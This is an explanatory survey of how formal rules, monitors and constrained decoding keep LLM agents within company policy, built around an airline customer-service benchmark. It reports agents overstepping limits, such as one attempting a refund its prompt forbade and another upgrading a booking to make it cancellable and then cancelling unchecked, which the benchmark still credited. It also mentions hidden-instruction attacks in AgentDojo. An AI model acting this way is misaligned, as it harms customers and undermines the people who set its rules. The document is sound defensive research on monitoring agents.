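# Formal policies as constraints on the plans and decoding of LLM agents

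## How an LLM agent plans, and where a formal rule can act

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop with tools. The model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input before the next proposal. Companies use agents for customer service, software engineering and office tasks, where a wrong action can cancel a booking or send money to the wrong account. A formal policy is a set of rules about those actions, written precisely enough for a program to check whether a record of actions complies. A developer can apply the rules at several points between the model's first token and the resulting change in, for example, an airline's database, and what the developer can guarantee depends on which point they choose.

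### From token probabilities to a plan

The model itself never touches a database. It takes a text as input and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) as the next token. Decoding software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product of small choices:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | input) = P(x₁ | input) × P(x₂ | input, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | input, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

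A tool call is an output in a fixed format that gives the name of a tool and then its arguments, usually as structured data between two markers. The developer describes the available tools in the model's input, and the model writes, token by token, something like "cancel reservation, ID RES123". At that point the model has only produced text, and the reservation has not been cancelled.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the loop into steps. The model generates an output. A runtime program parses the output, extracts the tool call and adds a copy of it to the model's input. A tool runner executes the call, which is the only step that changes the tools' data. The runtime then appends the result to the input, and the model generates again. If an output contains no tool call, it goes to the user as text and the session ends. A program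 running alongside the loop can keep a trace, the ordered record of calls, arguments and results. The model's input holds much the same information, but a program that searches the trace will not miss entries that the model might overlook.

An agent in this loop can plan multiple steps in two ways. It can choose one call at a time, so that the plan exists only in hindsight, or it can write down all the steps before carrying them out. Choosing call by call lets the agent use each result to make the next choice, while a written plan lets a person or a program inspect the later steps before an early one does something irreversible. Neither approach is best in every case. *DisasterBench* (2026) compared five planning methods on 14 models, scoring multi-step tool workflows by exact match. Smaller models almost always did best with ReAct, which alternates short reasoning with single actions, and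 gained up to 17 percentage points over reasoning the plan through in one pass. The strongest models scored highest with methods that search among candidate plans, with GPT-5.4 reaching 65.67% and a Gemini model 73.39%. Scores differed much more between strong and weak models than between methods.

### The airline agent

The standard test case for such rules is an airline's customer-service agent from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and works with a booking database. A later version, *τ²-Bench* (2025), also includes the airline agent. The agent can book, change and cancel flights, and it receives the airline's written policy as its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reprints the cancellation clause, which lets the agent cancel only a whole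 trip that the customer has not begun to fly. If the customer has used any segment, the agent must transfer the case to a human.

The policy also warns that the booking interface does not check the cancellation rules and that the agent must do so itself. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes that this warning appears twice. If the model sends the call, the software will cancel even a partly flown trip.

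He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, turn the case into a small worked example: a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123. A compliant agent looks the reservation up, calls a tool that reports whether all its flights are still unflown, and cancels only if the answer is yes. (It must also check other conditions, such as the time since booking.) They write the flown-status rule as a formula over the trace, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

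∀c : Cancel. ∃c′ : NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.result = true

For every cancellation c, there must be a flown-status check c′ that came earlier (≺), had the same reservation ID (rid), and returned "true", meaning the customer has flown nothing.

### Why the prompt and the single call are not enough

The policy text in the prompt makes compliant calls more likely, but it does not reduce the probability of a forbidden call to zero. If a premature cancellation still has a probability of a few percent after a long conversation, the decoder will sometimes sample it, and the booking interface will accept the call.

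How often an agent breaks a policy stated in its prompt depends on the model and the case. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) had human reviewers label agent runs on 300 risky cases. Without the policy in the prompt, 286 runs violated it; with the policy, 122 did. Adding the policy reduced GPT-5.4's violations from 58 in 60 cases to 18, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 still had 15 and the small GPT-5.4 nano had 51. The cases were chosen to be risky, so the overall rate of 41% doesn't estimate violations in ordinary traffic, but the spread between models shows that developers can't rely on a written rule being followed. In a retail test by Kamath and colleagues, a scripted customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted it although its system prompt plainly ruled it out.

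Checking each call in isolation before it runs can enforce conditions such as a valid reservation ID or a positive payment, but not rules that depend on earlier calls. He and colleagues call conditions on a single call tool contracts and separate them from policy specifications, which constrain sequences of calls. The flown-status rule is a policy specification. The call "cancel RES123" is legal only if an earlier check on RES123 returned "true". It is illegal if the agent made no check, checked only another reservation, or got "false". The text of the call is identical in all these cases, so telling them apart requires the history of earlier calls and their results.

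For some rules, the checking program can avoid this problem by looking up the flown status in the reservation database at the moment of cancellation, so it doesn't need the agent's history. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses both approaches for the airline. It requires an earlier reservation lookup and separately blocks the cancellation of any trip with a flown segment. The second rule is arguably closer to the airline's policy, which forbids cancelling a flown trip but doesn't name a tool for checking. Other rules do depend on history. For example, the airline requires the customer's explicit "yes" before any change to a booking, and a flight database doesn't record that consent.

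### Four places to enforce a rule

| Where the rule acts | What the enforcing program must see | What access to the model it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | The unfinished output, the trace so far, and the probability of every candidate token | Full next-token probabilities and the means to change them |
| Completed tool call | The tool name, the arguments and the trace; for some rules, the tool's own data | The output text |
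| Whole plan | Every step and branch in a language with exact meaning, plus a description of what each tool requires and returns | The output text, from a model able to write that language |
| Tool interface | The request as it reaches the service, and the service's records | None |

At the token level, a program can mask (remove) the tokens that would begin a cancellation until the trace contains a successful flown-status check. The model then continues with something permitted, perhaps the missing check. Kamath and colleagues report that commercial providers do not expose the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary, so a developer who rents such a model over the internet cannot exercise full token-level control. The provider could apply masks on its own servers, but the developer would then be limited to the kinds of rule the provider supports. Developers who run open-weight models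 on their own machines do not have this problem. For rented models, Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, discards a non-compliant call and prompts the model again, which requires processing the entire input again for each attempt.

A check on the completed call works with any model because it needs only the model's output text. But by the time the agent proposes a forbidden call, it may already have done something that leaves it no good way to continue, such as promising the customer a refund or booking the replacement flight.

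When a verifier checks a whole plan, it decides whether the plan complies before any tool runs. In the worked example of He and colleagues, the model's first plan for RES123 looks up the reservation, computes the hours since booking, cancels if the figure is 24 or less, and otherwise declines. The verifier rejects this plan because it has no flown-status check. Such a plan needs branches because the lookup's result is unknown at planning time, and the verifier has to show that every branch complies. The verifier cannot make the agent follow the plan afterwards.

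The tool interface is the place furthest from the model where a rule can act. The airline could build the flown-status test into its cancellation service. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems that work at this distance, including one that intercepts a browser's web requests and one that confines the processes in which tools run. Such systems cover actions that a check on tool calls may miss. For example, if the agent has a tool for running code and writes a script that contacts the booking service directly, a monitor on tool calls receives only a call to run the script, while the service receives a cancellation request. However, the service has no access to the conversation, so it cannot check whether the customer agreed to the cancellation.

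A developer can use more than one of the four. *Soteria* verifies a plan first and then checks every call, because verification may be incomplete and the agent may deviate from the plan.

### Guidance, blocking and what a guarantee covers

Some of these mechanisms guide the agent by changing what it proposes, and others only block a proposal from taking effect. The policy in the prompt is pure guidance, while a monitor that returns only "denied" is pure blocking. A mask does both, because it removes the forbidden token and the model must continue with a different one.

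The distinction matters because blocking alone can leave the agent stuck. When a monitor stops the premature cancellation of RES123, the agent might run the missing check, send the same call again, or tell the customer that the system is down. All three responses keep the rule, but only the first advances the task. He and colleagues therefore show the agent its verified plan as a list of remaining steps. The list shrinks as results arrive, so the agent can see the next permitted step after a block. In the default setting the agent can ignore the list, so the guarantee that the rule is kept comes from the monitor.

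That guarantee is always conditional on a set of assumptions A. If A holds, every trace the system can produce satisfies the encoded rules φ. For the airline, A includes at least that the flown-status tool returns the correct status, that every cancellation passes through the monitor, and that the monitor's record of the trace is complete. Zhou and Zhang list such dependencies for each family of mechanisms they survey, such as the fidelity of the rules, the coverage of events and the accuracy of the tool descriptions. *Soteria* checks one of these dependencies at run time. If a tool returns something its contract excludes, the system aborts, because the proof about the plan relied on that contract.

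The statement does not establish that φ captures what the airline meant by its policy, or that the customer gets served. An agent that declines every request, for example, never cancels a flown trip, so it satisfies a safety property (something bad never happens) but fails a liveness property (something required eventually happens).

### How well models plan under rules without enforcement

Most of this machinery is needed only because models do not reliably plan within stated rules. Two benchmarks from 2025 measured how far short they fell.

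*LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) generates planning puzzles automatically. It takes a problem from one of five environments (stacking blocks, routing parcels, pushing boxes, moving through a grid of rooms, household chores), computes a shortest plan, and then adds constraints that make this plan invalid while keeping the problem solvable. The constraints concern order in time. One type requires that if one condition ever holds, another must have held earlier, which is the form of the airline rule. A translator turns the problem and its constraints into English, the model writes a complete plan, and a verifier simulates it. In one example, reaching a red ball takes 4 actions without constraints, and 14 when the green door must stay locked and a purple box must end up in another room.

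Each environment had 150 problems with 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10 constraints. On the blocks problems, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found a shortest valid plan in 76% of cases with 1 constraint, 30% with 3, 26% with 5, 10% with 7 and 0% with 10. Models without a reasoning mode did far worse. With a single constraint, GPT-4.1 produced a valid blocks plan of any length 16% of the time. The typical errors were actions whose preconditions did not hold (such as picking up a box without facing it), invented facts about the current state, and misread constraints.

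The o3 series somewhat overstates the case because it counts a valid plan as a failure if it is longer than necessary, although one extra lookup by an airline's agent would not matter to the airline. The constraints also lengthen the plans, so the series mixes the difficulty of obeying rules with the difficulty of planning further ahead. Still, with ten constraints, most of the models failed to produce any valid plan for most problems.

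In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) took 100 problems each from BlocksWorld (stacking blocks) and CoinCollector (finding a coin in a house) and added only one handwritten constraint to each problem, averaging about 16 words. A constraint could alter the starting state or the goal, restrict the actions (for example, after moving the red block, the planner must move the yellow one next), or restrict the states the plan passes through. A validator then ran each plan against a hand-checked formal model of the problem. The table gives the percentage of correct plans for four of the language models when they wrote the plan directly.

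| Model | BlocksWorld, no constraint | BlocksWorld, one constraint | CoinCollector, no constraint | CoinCollector, one constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 98 | 59 | 93 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 | 54 | 89 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 92 | 48 | 84 | 48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 | 28 | 96 | 52 |

Adding a one-sentence constraint cuts a model's score by about half, a little less for the strongest. When Huang and colleagues replaced all the names in BlocksWorld with nonsense words, Gemini-3-Flash's score fell from 98 to 88 without a constraint and from 59 to 25 with one, which suggests that some of the higher scores depend partly on familiarity with a decades-old puzzle.

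They also tried having the model translate the problem into a formal language and leaving the planning to a solver. In one version, the model wrote the problem in PDDL (a standard language for planning problems), then edited it to add the constraint, and had up to three attempts to fix errors. This raised Gemini-3-Flash's constrained score on BlocksWorld from 59 to 76, but its score on CoinCollector was 57, the same as with direct planning. For Qwen3-32B, the procedure lowered the BlocksWorld score from 28 to 24. The solver doesn't introduce mistakes, but it can't correct for a model that writes down the wrong problem.

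Both studies use puzzles in which the model writes its plan in one go and never sees a result, so neither measures an agent at work. Benchmarks from 2026 are closer to agent work and show similar difficulties. The best model in *DeepPlanning* (2026) produced fully correct travel plans in 35.0% of cases, although most models met most of the individual requirements. Compounding errors partly explain this gap, since an agent that satisfies each of 20 independent requirements with probability 0.95 satisfies all of them only 36% of the time. *ConstraintBench* (2026) gave six frontier models 200 optimization problems, which are not agent tasks but do isolate the handling of constraints. The best model's answers satisfied every constraint in 65.0% of cases. Averages by problem type ranged from 85.0% for choosing facility locations to 0.8% for assigning crews.

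*AdaPlanBench* (2026) revealed constraints one at a time during a conversation, as real customers tend to. Planning quality fell as constraints accumulated, though much less for stronger models. Giving the model a list of every constraint disclosed so far improved accuracy only a little, so forgetting cannot be the main cause. Such scores go out of date within months, and newer models will probably do better on all of these tests, but even rare errors matter to an airline. An agent that handles 100,000 cancellations a month and cancels prematurely in one case out of a thousand would cancel a hundred flown trips or unchecked bookings every month, even with the rule in its prompt.

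## Writing the rules and checking that they say what the policy means

A human employee can apply the airline's rule against cancelling a partly flown trip without being told which record shows whether a flight was flown, whether last week's check still counts, or what to do when a customer has two bookings. The developer of a monitor has to settle these questions in advance, and does so, sometimes without noticing, by choosing a language for the rule and writing the rule in it.

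### The cancellation rule in three languages

In its simplest form the rule is a condition on a single call. Before the monitor lets Cancel(rid) through, it evaluates

unflown(rid) = true

where *unflown* is a small function that reads the reservation database. Someone has to write that function, and its answer must still be correct when the cancellation runs. Kamath and colleagues, whose rules can call such functions, assume that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime.

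Without such a function, the monitor has to rely on the trace. The simplest device that can remember anything about a trace is a finite automaton. Three states are enough for one reservation:

| Current state | Check returns "true" | Check returns "false" | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | Checked | Unchecked | Violated |
| Checked | Checked | Unchecked | Checked |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

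The monitor starts in "unchecked", follows one transition per call, and refuses any call that would lead to "violated". This works for a customer with one reservation but can fail for a customer with two. Suppose RES123 is partly flown and RES456 is untouched. The agent checks RES456, gets "true", and cancels RES123. The automaton's input contains only tool names and results, so it receives "check: true" followed by "cancel" and accepts the cancellation.

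The developer could give the automaton separate symbols for each reservation, but then its states must record which reservations have passed the check. With n reservations, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of passed ones. Each set needs its own state, because any two sets differ in at least one reservation, which can legally be cancelled in one case but not the other. The automaton therefore needs at least 2ⁿ + 1 states, including "violated", or 1,048,577 for 20 reservations. An airline also issues new reservation numbers all day, so an automaton built in advance would lack symbols for them.

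A first-order formula avoids the problem with variables. The version by He and colleagues was:

∀c : Cancel. ∃c′ : NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.result = true

The condition c′.rid = c.rid rejects the trace in which the agent checked RES456 and cancelled RES123. To evaluate the formula, a monitor searches the entries before each cancellation for a matching check. It needs no solver, because every value in the trace is already known.

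The formula and the automaton still disagree on one kind of trace. Suppose a check on RES123 returned "true", the customer then flew the first leg, and a second check returned "false". The automaton goes back to "unchecked" and refuses the cancellation. The formula accepts it, because one earlier "true" is enough. To close the gap, the developer can add inside the formula that no later check on the same reservation returned "false":

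¬∃d : NoFlown. c′ ≺ d ∧ d ≺ c ∧ d.rid = c.rid ∧ d.result = false

Temporal logic expresses order without naming positions in the trace. With G for "always" and O for "at some earlier point", the rule becomes G(cancel → O checked). If *cancel* and *checked* are plain true-or-false facts, this formula, like the automaton, cannot distinguish reservation numbers, and standard methods can translate it into an automaton. First-order temporal logic brings variables back, and Kamath and colleagues' rule language is close to it. Branching-time logic can also describe the alternative continuations of a plan.

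Developers have also used languages outside this family. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes systems that compile written policies into Datalog (a logic language for querying facts), Cedar (a language for access permissions) and Python code. In the paper's own system, rules can use only conditions from a fixed list that a programmer prepared.

| Language | Can it tie the check to the same reservation? | How a program decides compliance | Main drawback |
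|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on one call | Yes, with a database lookup | Evaluates the condition at the call | No memory of earlier calls, such as the customer's consent |
| Automaton or simple temporal logic over tool names | No | Follows one transition per call | The number of states explodes once data matter |
| First-order formula over the trace | Yes | Searches the trace; for a whole plan, calls a solver | The solver may fail to reach an answer |
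| General program code | Yes | Runs the code | Tests cover only the cases someone tried |
| Fixed list of named conditions | Only if a programmer built it in | Evaluates the named condition | No rule can go beyond the list |

More expressive languages are harder to analyse. Cedar has an analyser that finds rules which conflict or can never apply, and Datalog allows similar checks for contradiction and redundancy. Developers mostly have to rely on tests to check a policy written in Python. A sensible choice is probably the least expressive language that can express the policy. For the airline, that means a language with variables or database lookups.

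### Rules about where a value comes from

Suppose the cancelled trip earns a refund, and the agent takes the amount from the customer's message or makes it up. A condition such as "the amount is positive" will not catch this. He and colleagues write a data-flow rule for the case:

∀c : Refund. ∃c′ : GetResv. c′.result ⇝ c.amount ∧ c′.rid = c.rid

The arrow ⇝ means the amount depends on data the reservation lookup returned. To check this in a plan, the verifier keeps a set of tags for every variable. A variable filled from a lookup carries the lookup's tag. A variable computed from other variables carries all their tags, and a constant carries none. An amount computed as "fare minus fee" therefore passes, and an amount of 500 that the model wrote into the plan fails.

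Dependence is a weak requirement, though, because "fare times ten" carries the same tag as "fare". The verifier also gives every reservation lookup the same tag, so in a plan that looks up two reservations, the amount could come from the wrong one. If the correct amount is in the record, the developer can require equality instead (c.amount = c′.result.fare), which is stronger and needs no tags. The 24 rules that He and colleagues used for the airline express all data dependencies as such comparisons, and ⇝ appears only in an illustrative example.

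### Rules about what must still happen

The airline might also want every support ticket that the agent opens to be closed again:

∀o : OpenTicket. ∃k : CloseTicket. o ≺ k ∧ k.id = o.result.id

On paper this looks like the cancellation rule with the order reversed. For a monitor it is a different kind of rule. Once the trace contains a cancellation of RES123 with no check before it, no later call can repair the trace. An open ticket, by contrast, can always be closed by the next call. The cancellation rule is a safety property and the ticket rule a liveness property. With σ for a complete run, π for a finite beginning and ρ for a continuation, the definitions are:

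- φ is a safety property if every run σ that breaks φ has a finite beginning π such that πρ breaks φ for every ρ.
- φ is a liveness property if for every finite π there is some ρ such that πρ satisfies φ.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider proved that a monitor which can only watch a run and stop it can enforce only safety properties. To enforce a rule, the monitor must stop every run that breaks it and leave every compliant run alone, based only on the calls made so far. If some continuation would comply, the monitor must let the run go on, because the agent may take that continuation. So it may stop a run only when every continuation breaks the rule, and it can catch all violations only if every violating run reaches such a point, which is the definition of a safety property. With an open ticket, that point never comes, because the agent could still close it, and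 stopping the agent would leave the ticket open for good.

In *Edit Automata* (2005), Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied stronger monitors that can also suppress or insert actions, and can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. A monitor that can insert calls could close the ticket itself at the end of the session, although the problem might still be unsolved. A monitor can also hold an action back until the rest of the required sequence has arrived, for example by keeping an email in a queue until the agent has logged it. That would not work for tickets, because the agent learns the ticket number from the result of the opening call and so cannot propose the matching closing call while the monitor holds the opening one.

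Monitors for LLM agents usually refuse single calls and let the run continue, and many also control whether the session may end. The monitor by He and colleagues evaluates safety rules before each call and liveness rules when the task is complete. One of their liveness rules requires an agent that writes a file to read it later. Kamath and colleagues add an explicit end marker to the trace and return an error if the marked trace breaks a rule. Both designs replace "eventually" with "before the session ends", and a finished trace can break that version of the rule. The monitor can then refuse a normal ending, but it still depends on the model to propose the missing call. A deadline has a similar effect. If the agent must close a ticket within five calls, five calls without a closure break the rule permanently.

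### From the document to a draft

The first step is to turn the policy document into a list of rules. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, a study from IBM Research, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) split the airline's cancellation passage into three parts. A customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, an economy ticket can be cancelled only if the customer has travel insurance and its conditions are met. In every case, the agent must first get explicit confirmation. All three govern the same tool, but checking them requires different evidence: the booking time, the insurance record and the conversation.

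Some policy clauses don't govern tools. For example, a monitor that inspects only tool calls can't check a rule about what the agent may tell customers. He et al. therefore went through each policy clause by clause and required a formula only for rules that concern state-changing actions and can be checked from a trace.

Zwerdling and colleagues measured how well models list the policy passages that govern each tool. One of them made a reference list for the airline's 14 tools, and two others reviewed it. GPT-4o, one of the two best models by overall score, found 77% of the relevant passages, and 88% of the passages it listed were correct, for a combined F1 score of 0.80. When the researchers padded the document with irrelevant policies, the score fell to between 0.65 and 0.73, with a smaller drop when the relevant text was at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found only 57% of the relevant passages,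 and 82% of the passages it listed were correct.

These models are old, and current ones very likely do better, but it is still useful to know that four of the five missed more than they wrongly included. Yu and colleagues cite a similar pattern for AgentSpec, a system that enforces rules at run time. Of the rules a model generated for embodied agents, 95.56% were correct, but they covered only 70.96% of what was needed. Omissions are the worse error because, as Zwerdling and colleagues point out, an expert can strike a bad entry from a list more easily than notice a missing one.

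The next step is to turn each clause into a rule. He et al. give a model the policy and the tool definitions, including input types, output types and comments, and let it write formulas freely. People then correct the formulas and add missing ones. Yu et al. restrict the model much more, allowing it only to complete the phrase "block when …" with a condition from the fixed list, which has 34 entries across three customer-service domains. In an earlier version with free wording, the model sometimes reversed a rule and blocked the permitted case. That error disappeared with the fixed list. The system also drafts every rule five times and keeps only versions that appear in a majority of the drafts, since the model's output varies even at the most deterministic setting.

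The form of a rule also determines what happens when information is missing. If the agent has never checked whether a trip was flown, "Block the cancellation if the trip is known to be flown" allows the cancellation, while "Block the cancellation until the trip is known to be unflown" stops it. Yu and colleagues' compiler generally uses the second form for anything that needs confirmation or authorization.

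### Fitting the draft to the real tools

A formula can be right about the policy and wrong about the software. The flown-status formula above assumes a tool that takes a reservation number. In He and colleagues' full list of rules, the tool takes a list of flights instead, so the formula has to go through the reservation lookup:

∀c : Cancel. ∃c′ : GetResv. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ ∃d : NoFlown. d ≺ c ∧ d.flights = c′.result.flights ∧ d.result = true

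The agent must have looked up the same reservation and run the check on exactly the flights that the lookup returned. The simpler formula compares a field that the tool doesn't have.

Yu and colleagues counted how often such mismatches occur. Their compiler used a 26-billion-parameter open-weight model to draft rules for the airline and retail domains of *τ²-Bench*, then checked every draft against the tool definitions.

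| Defect | Example | Airline (79 drafts) | Retail (53 drafts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | "Authenticate first" blocks the two lookups that authenticate the customer | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for a read-only tool | The customer must approve a flight-status check | 5 | 0 |
| The condition reads an argument that the tool lacks | A condition on a reservation number guards a tool without one | 8 | 1 |
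| No available tool can satisfy the condition | Authentication in a domain without an authentication tool | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers "all tools" and cannot be narrowed | A clause that names no particular action | 11 | 2 |
| Total | | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

A monitor would enforce rules with these defects exactly as written. The first defect would prevent any retail customer from getting past authentication. After repairs, majority voting and the merging of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. Without the checks, most of the resulting rules were inoperable in both domains.

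Rules drafted by a stronger model still needed checking. Of 91 drafts from a frontier model, six referred to an argument that their tool does not take. Another of the model's rules would have blocked every call to the 14 airline tools, because it required authentication and the airline has no tool for authenticating anyone.

All of these checks compare the names of tools and arguments in a rule with those in the tool definitions and in two small tables, which record the tools that can satisfy each condition and the arguments it reads. The checks take milliseconds and need no solver. Because they examine each rule separately, they would pass two rules that each block the tool the other needs, which would leave the agent stuck.

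Repairing a rule can also reduce an agent's success on legitimate tasks. *AgentDojo* is a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in data that the agent reads. In its workplace-chat tasks, one drafted rule checked an argument called "recipient", which the tool it guarded didn't have, so the rule never fired. The compiler replaced the condition with a broader one that covers any target of the call. Attacks that got a call executed fell from 15 in 105 to none, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. The broader condition blocks targets that the user hasn't named, including those the agent properly found by reading.

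### Testing rules on permitted and forbidden traces

Checks on names cannot show that a rule means what the clause means. For that, the developer needs example traces with known answers. A small set for the cancellation rule could look like this:

| Trace | Correct verdict | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Look up RES123, check it: "true", cancel it | Permitted | The rule blocks everything |
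| Look up RES123, cancel it | Forbidden | The rule is missing or never fires |
| Check RES123: "false", cancel it | Forbidden | The rule ignores the result |
| Check RES456: "true", cancel RES123 | Forbidden | The rule ignores the reservation number |
| Cancel RES123, then check it: "true" | Forbidden | The rule ignores the order |
| Check RES123: "true", check it again: "false", cancel it | Forbidden | The rule accepts an outdated check |
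| Look up and check both reservations: "true", cancel both | Permitted | The rule allows only one cancellation per session |

The three-state automaton fails the fourth test and passes the others. The first-order formula without its additional clause fails only the sixth.

Zwerdling and colleagues let a model write such tests. For each clause, their system generates example requests that comply with it and others that violate it, and turns them into tests. A model then writes Python guard code for each tool until the code passes or the attempts run out. Each guard runs just before its tool. To grade the guards independently, the researchers wrote 61 tests by hand, 25 for permitted and 36 for forbidden cases, covering the six airline tools that change data. Guards written by GPT-4.1 passed 82% of these tests on average when built from the human list of clauses, and 75% when built from the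 model's list. The rate for individual tools ranged from 54% to 100%. Permitted cases failed more often than forbidden ones, mostly because the guard code contained invented elements and crashed, which blocks legitimate requests.

The generated tests can contain the same errors as the rules they check. If the model misreads a clause when it lists the policy, it writes tests for the misreading, and the guard passes them. The hand-written tests caught errors that the generated ones missed, so a developer should keep at least some tests that a person wrote directly from the policy.

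Recorded sessions are another source of examples. Yu and colleagues replay each rule over transcripts of an agent that worked without a monitor, and count the calls it would have refused in successful sessions. In a telecom domain, the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" had become a rule against sending a request *while a bill is overdue*. Every name in the rule was correct, but on replay it refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful sessions. The same condition on the tool that resumes a suspended phone line refused none of 44 calls and was worth keeping.

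Replay mainly finds rules that are too strict, because a rule that fails to fire when it should looks the same as one that had nothing to stop. Replay also depends on the benchmark's definition of success. He et al. describe an airline session in which the agent upgraded a reservation to business class to make it cancellable, then cancelled it without checking the flown status. The benchmark gave full credit because the reservation ended up cancelled as expected. Replay would therefore count a rule that refused the cancellation as blocking a call in a successful session.

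A solver can search cases that nobody has recorded. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, describe each situation with a finite set of attributes, let a model draft rules over them, and state separately what must never happen. The solver then looks for a situation r and a decision v that satisfy

Domain(r) ∧ Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬Assertion(r, v)

that is, a possible situation in which the rules lead to a decision that the assertion excludes. For the airline, the assertion might be that the monitor never allows the cancellation of a flown trip. If the solver finds a case, the developer gets a concrete counterexample. If it finds none, the rules keep the assertion in every situation that the attributes can describe. Administrators still review the rules before use, because someone had to choose the assertions, and a misreading that they do not cover will pass. The same technique can compare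 two independently written formulas by searching for a trace that only one of them accepts. Each such trace is a question for whoever wrote the policy.

### What errors remain

He and colleagues report that writing the rules took a few hours for each of three domains, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the model's output. They ended up with 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for retail, and 41 for a set of file, document and terminal tasks. There are fewer distinct rules than formulas, since six of the retail formulas apply the same authentication rule to different tools. He and colleagues hope to reduce the manual work with automatic formalization, and cite An and colleagues' *A neurosymbolic approach to natural language formalization and verification* (2026) as an example.

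A few hours per domain is little work. But even after the manual validation, they found and corrected wrongly encoded and missing rules while auditing their experimental results. They do not report how many. An airline that deploys such rules would discover the same errors in production unless it runs a comparable audit first.

The published airline list still contains gaps. The policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. One formula allows either amount and another allows either status, so an agent that pays $100 per passenger for a delay breaks neither. The formula for cancellation allows any insured ticket, while the policy also requires that the insurance cover the customer's reason. The monitor would therefore let an insured customer cancel after simply changing their mind, although the example plan from He and colleagues does test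 whether the reason is health or weather. Both gaps come from writing "A or B" where the policy ties each alternative to a condition, and a test for each pair of alternatives would reveal them.

Two competent teams can also formalize the same sentence differently. The retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer first. The rule from He and colleagues requires an earlier call to one of two identification tools. On its own, this rule accepts a call that returned "user not found", although a separate rule requires the order to appear in a customer profile that the agent has retrieved. Kamath and colleagues' rule for looking up an order requires that the identification succeeded and that the identified customer owns the order. Each team reports 100% conformance to its own rules on retail tasks.

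The most favourable result for automatic translation comes from Kamath and colleagues. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules from the policy text and ran them with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, as the agent. Conformance was 100% and compliant success was 42.11%, the same as with hand-written rules. The model's rules differed from the human ones mainly in checks that other rules already covered.

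This evidence is weaker than it seems. If the monitor and the evaluation use the same rules, 100% conformance is almost automatic. Compliant success is the informative figure, but it comes from one domain and one agent. Ordinary retail customers may never produce the traces on which the two sets of rules disagree. The prompt also gave Claude a documented list of functions for looking up an order's owner, status and payment method, so people had already done much of the work of fitting the rules to the tools.

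Yu and colleagues used a stricter test, scoring their compiled rules against a separate, hand-encoded version of the policy. The share of the agent's state-changing calls that broke a clause fell from 66.3% without a monitor to 2.6% with the compiled rules in the airline domain, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. With the rules, the airline agent made 116 state-changing calls instead of 353, yet it completed more of its tasks. Five compiled rules failed to stop the 40 retail calls that still broke a clause.

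Compiled rules can also be too broad. In Yu and colleagues' work, the clause "basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule that blocks the tool for updating a reservation's flights whenever the ticket is basic economy. They acknowledge that the rule is broader than the clause. The same tool handles cabin changes, which the policy permits and which the version by He and colleagues allows.

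The 66.3% figure depends on how one reads a single sentence in the policy, which requires the customer's explicit confirmation before a change. If a customer approves three changes with one "yes", it is unclear whether the agent has permission for all three or only for the first. Yu and colleagues' rules take the strict reading and require a separate confirmation for each change. Under the permissive reading, the agent without a monitor broke the policy in 36.8% of its state-changing calls instead of 66.3%. A solver cannot determine which reading is correct, so the developer has to ask the airline.

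## Ruling out tokens during decoding

A developer who runs an open-weight model can apply the finished rules at the earliest possible point, when the model chooses the next token. Constrained decoding can block a premature cancellation this way, but most people use it to produce valid JSON, database queries or program code, and most of the evidence on its side effects comes from those uses.

### One decoding step with a mask

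The software needs the rule in a form that it can follow token by token. For a list of permitted tool names, a finite automaton is enough. Arguments usually come as JSON, where lists and records can sit inside one another to any depth. Describing that takes a context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules that can express nesting. The decoding software then repeats one procedure for every token:

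1. It reads the current state, which summarises the output so far. With a grammar, the state includes a stack of the brackets and rules that are still open.
2. It finds the set M of tokens that leave at least one valid completion.
3. It sets the model's score for every other token to minus infinity, which makes the token's probability zero. This is the mask.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again (renormalization).
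5. It picks a token from the new distribution and updates the state with that token's characters.

Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, write the masking and renormalization as a single formula, here in slightly simplified notation:

P_mask(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) = P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) · 1[xₜ ∈ M] / Σ_{v ∈ M} P(v | x₁…xₜ₋₁)

The term 1[xₜ ∈ M] equals 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other.

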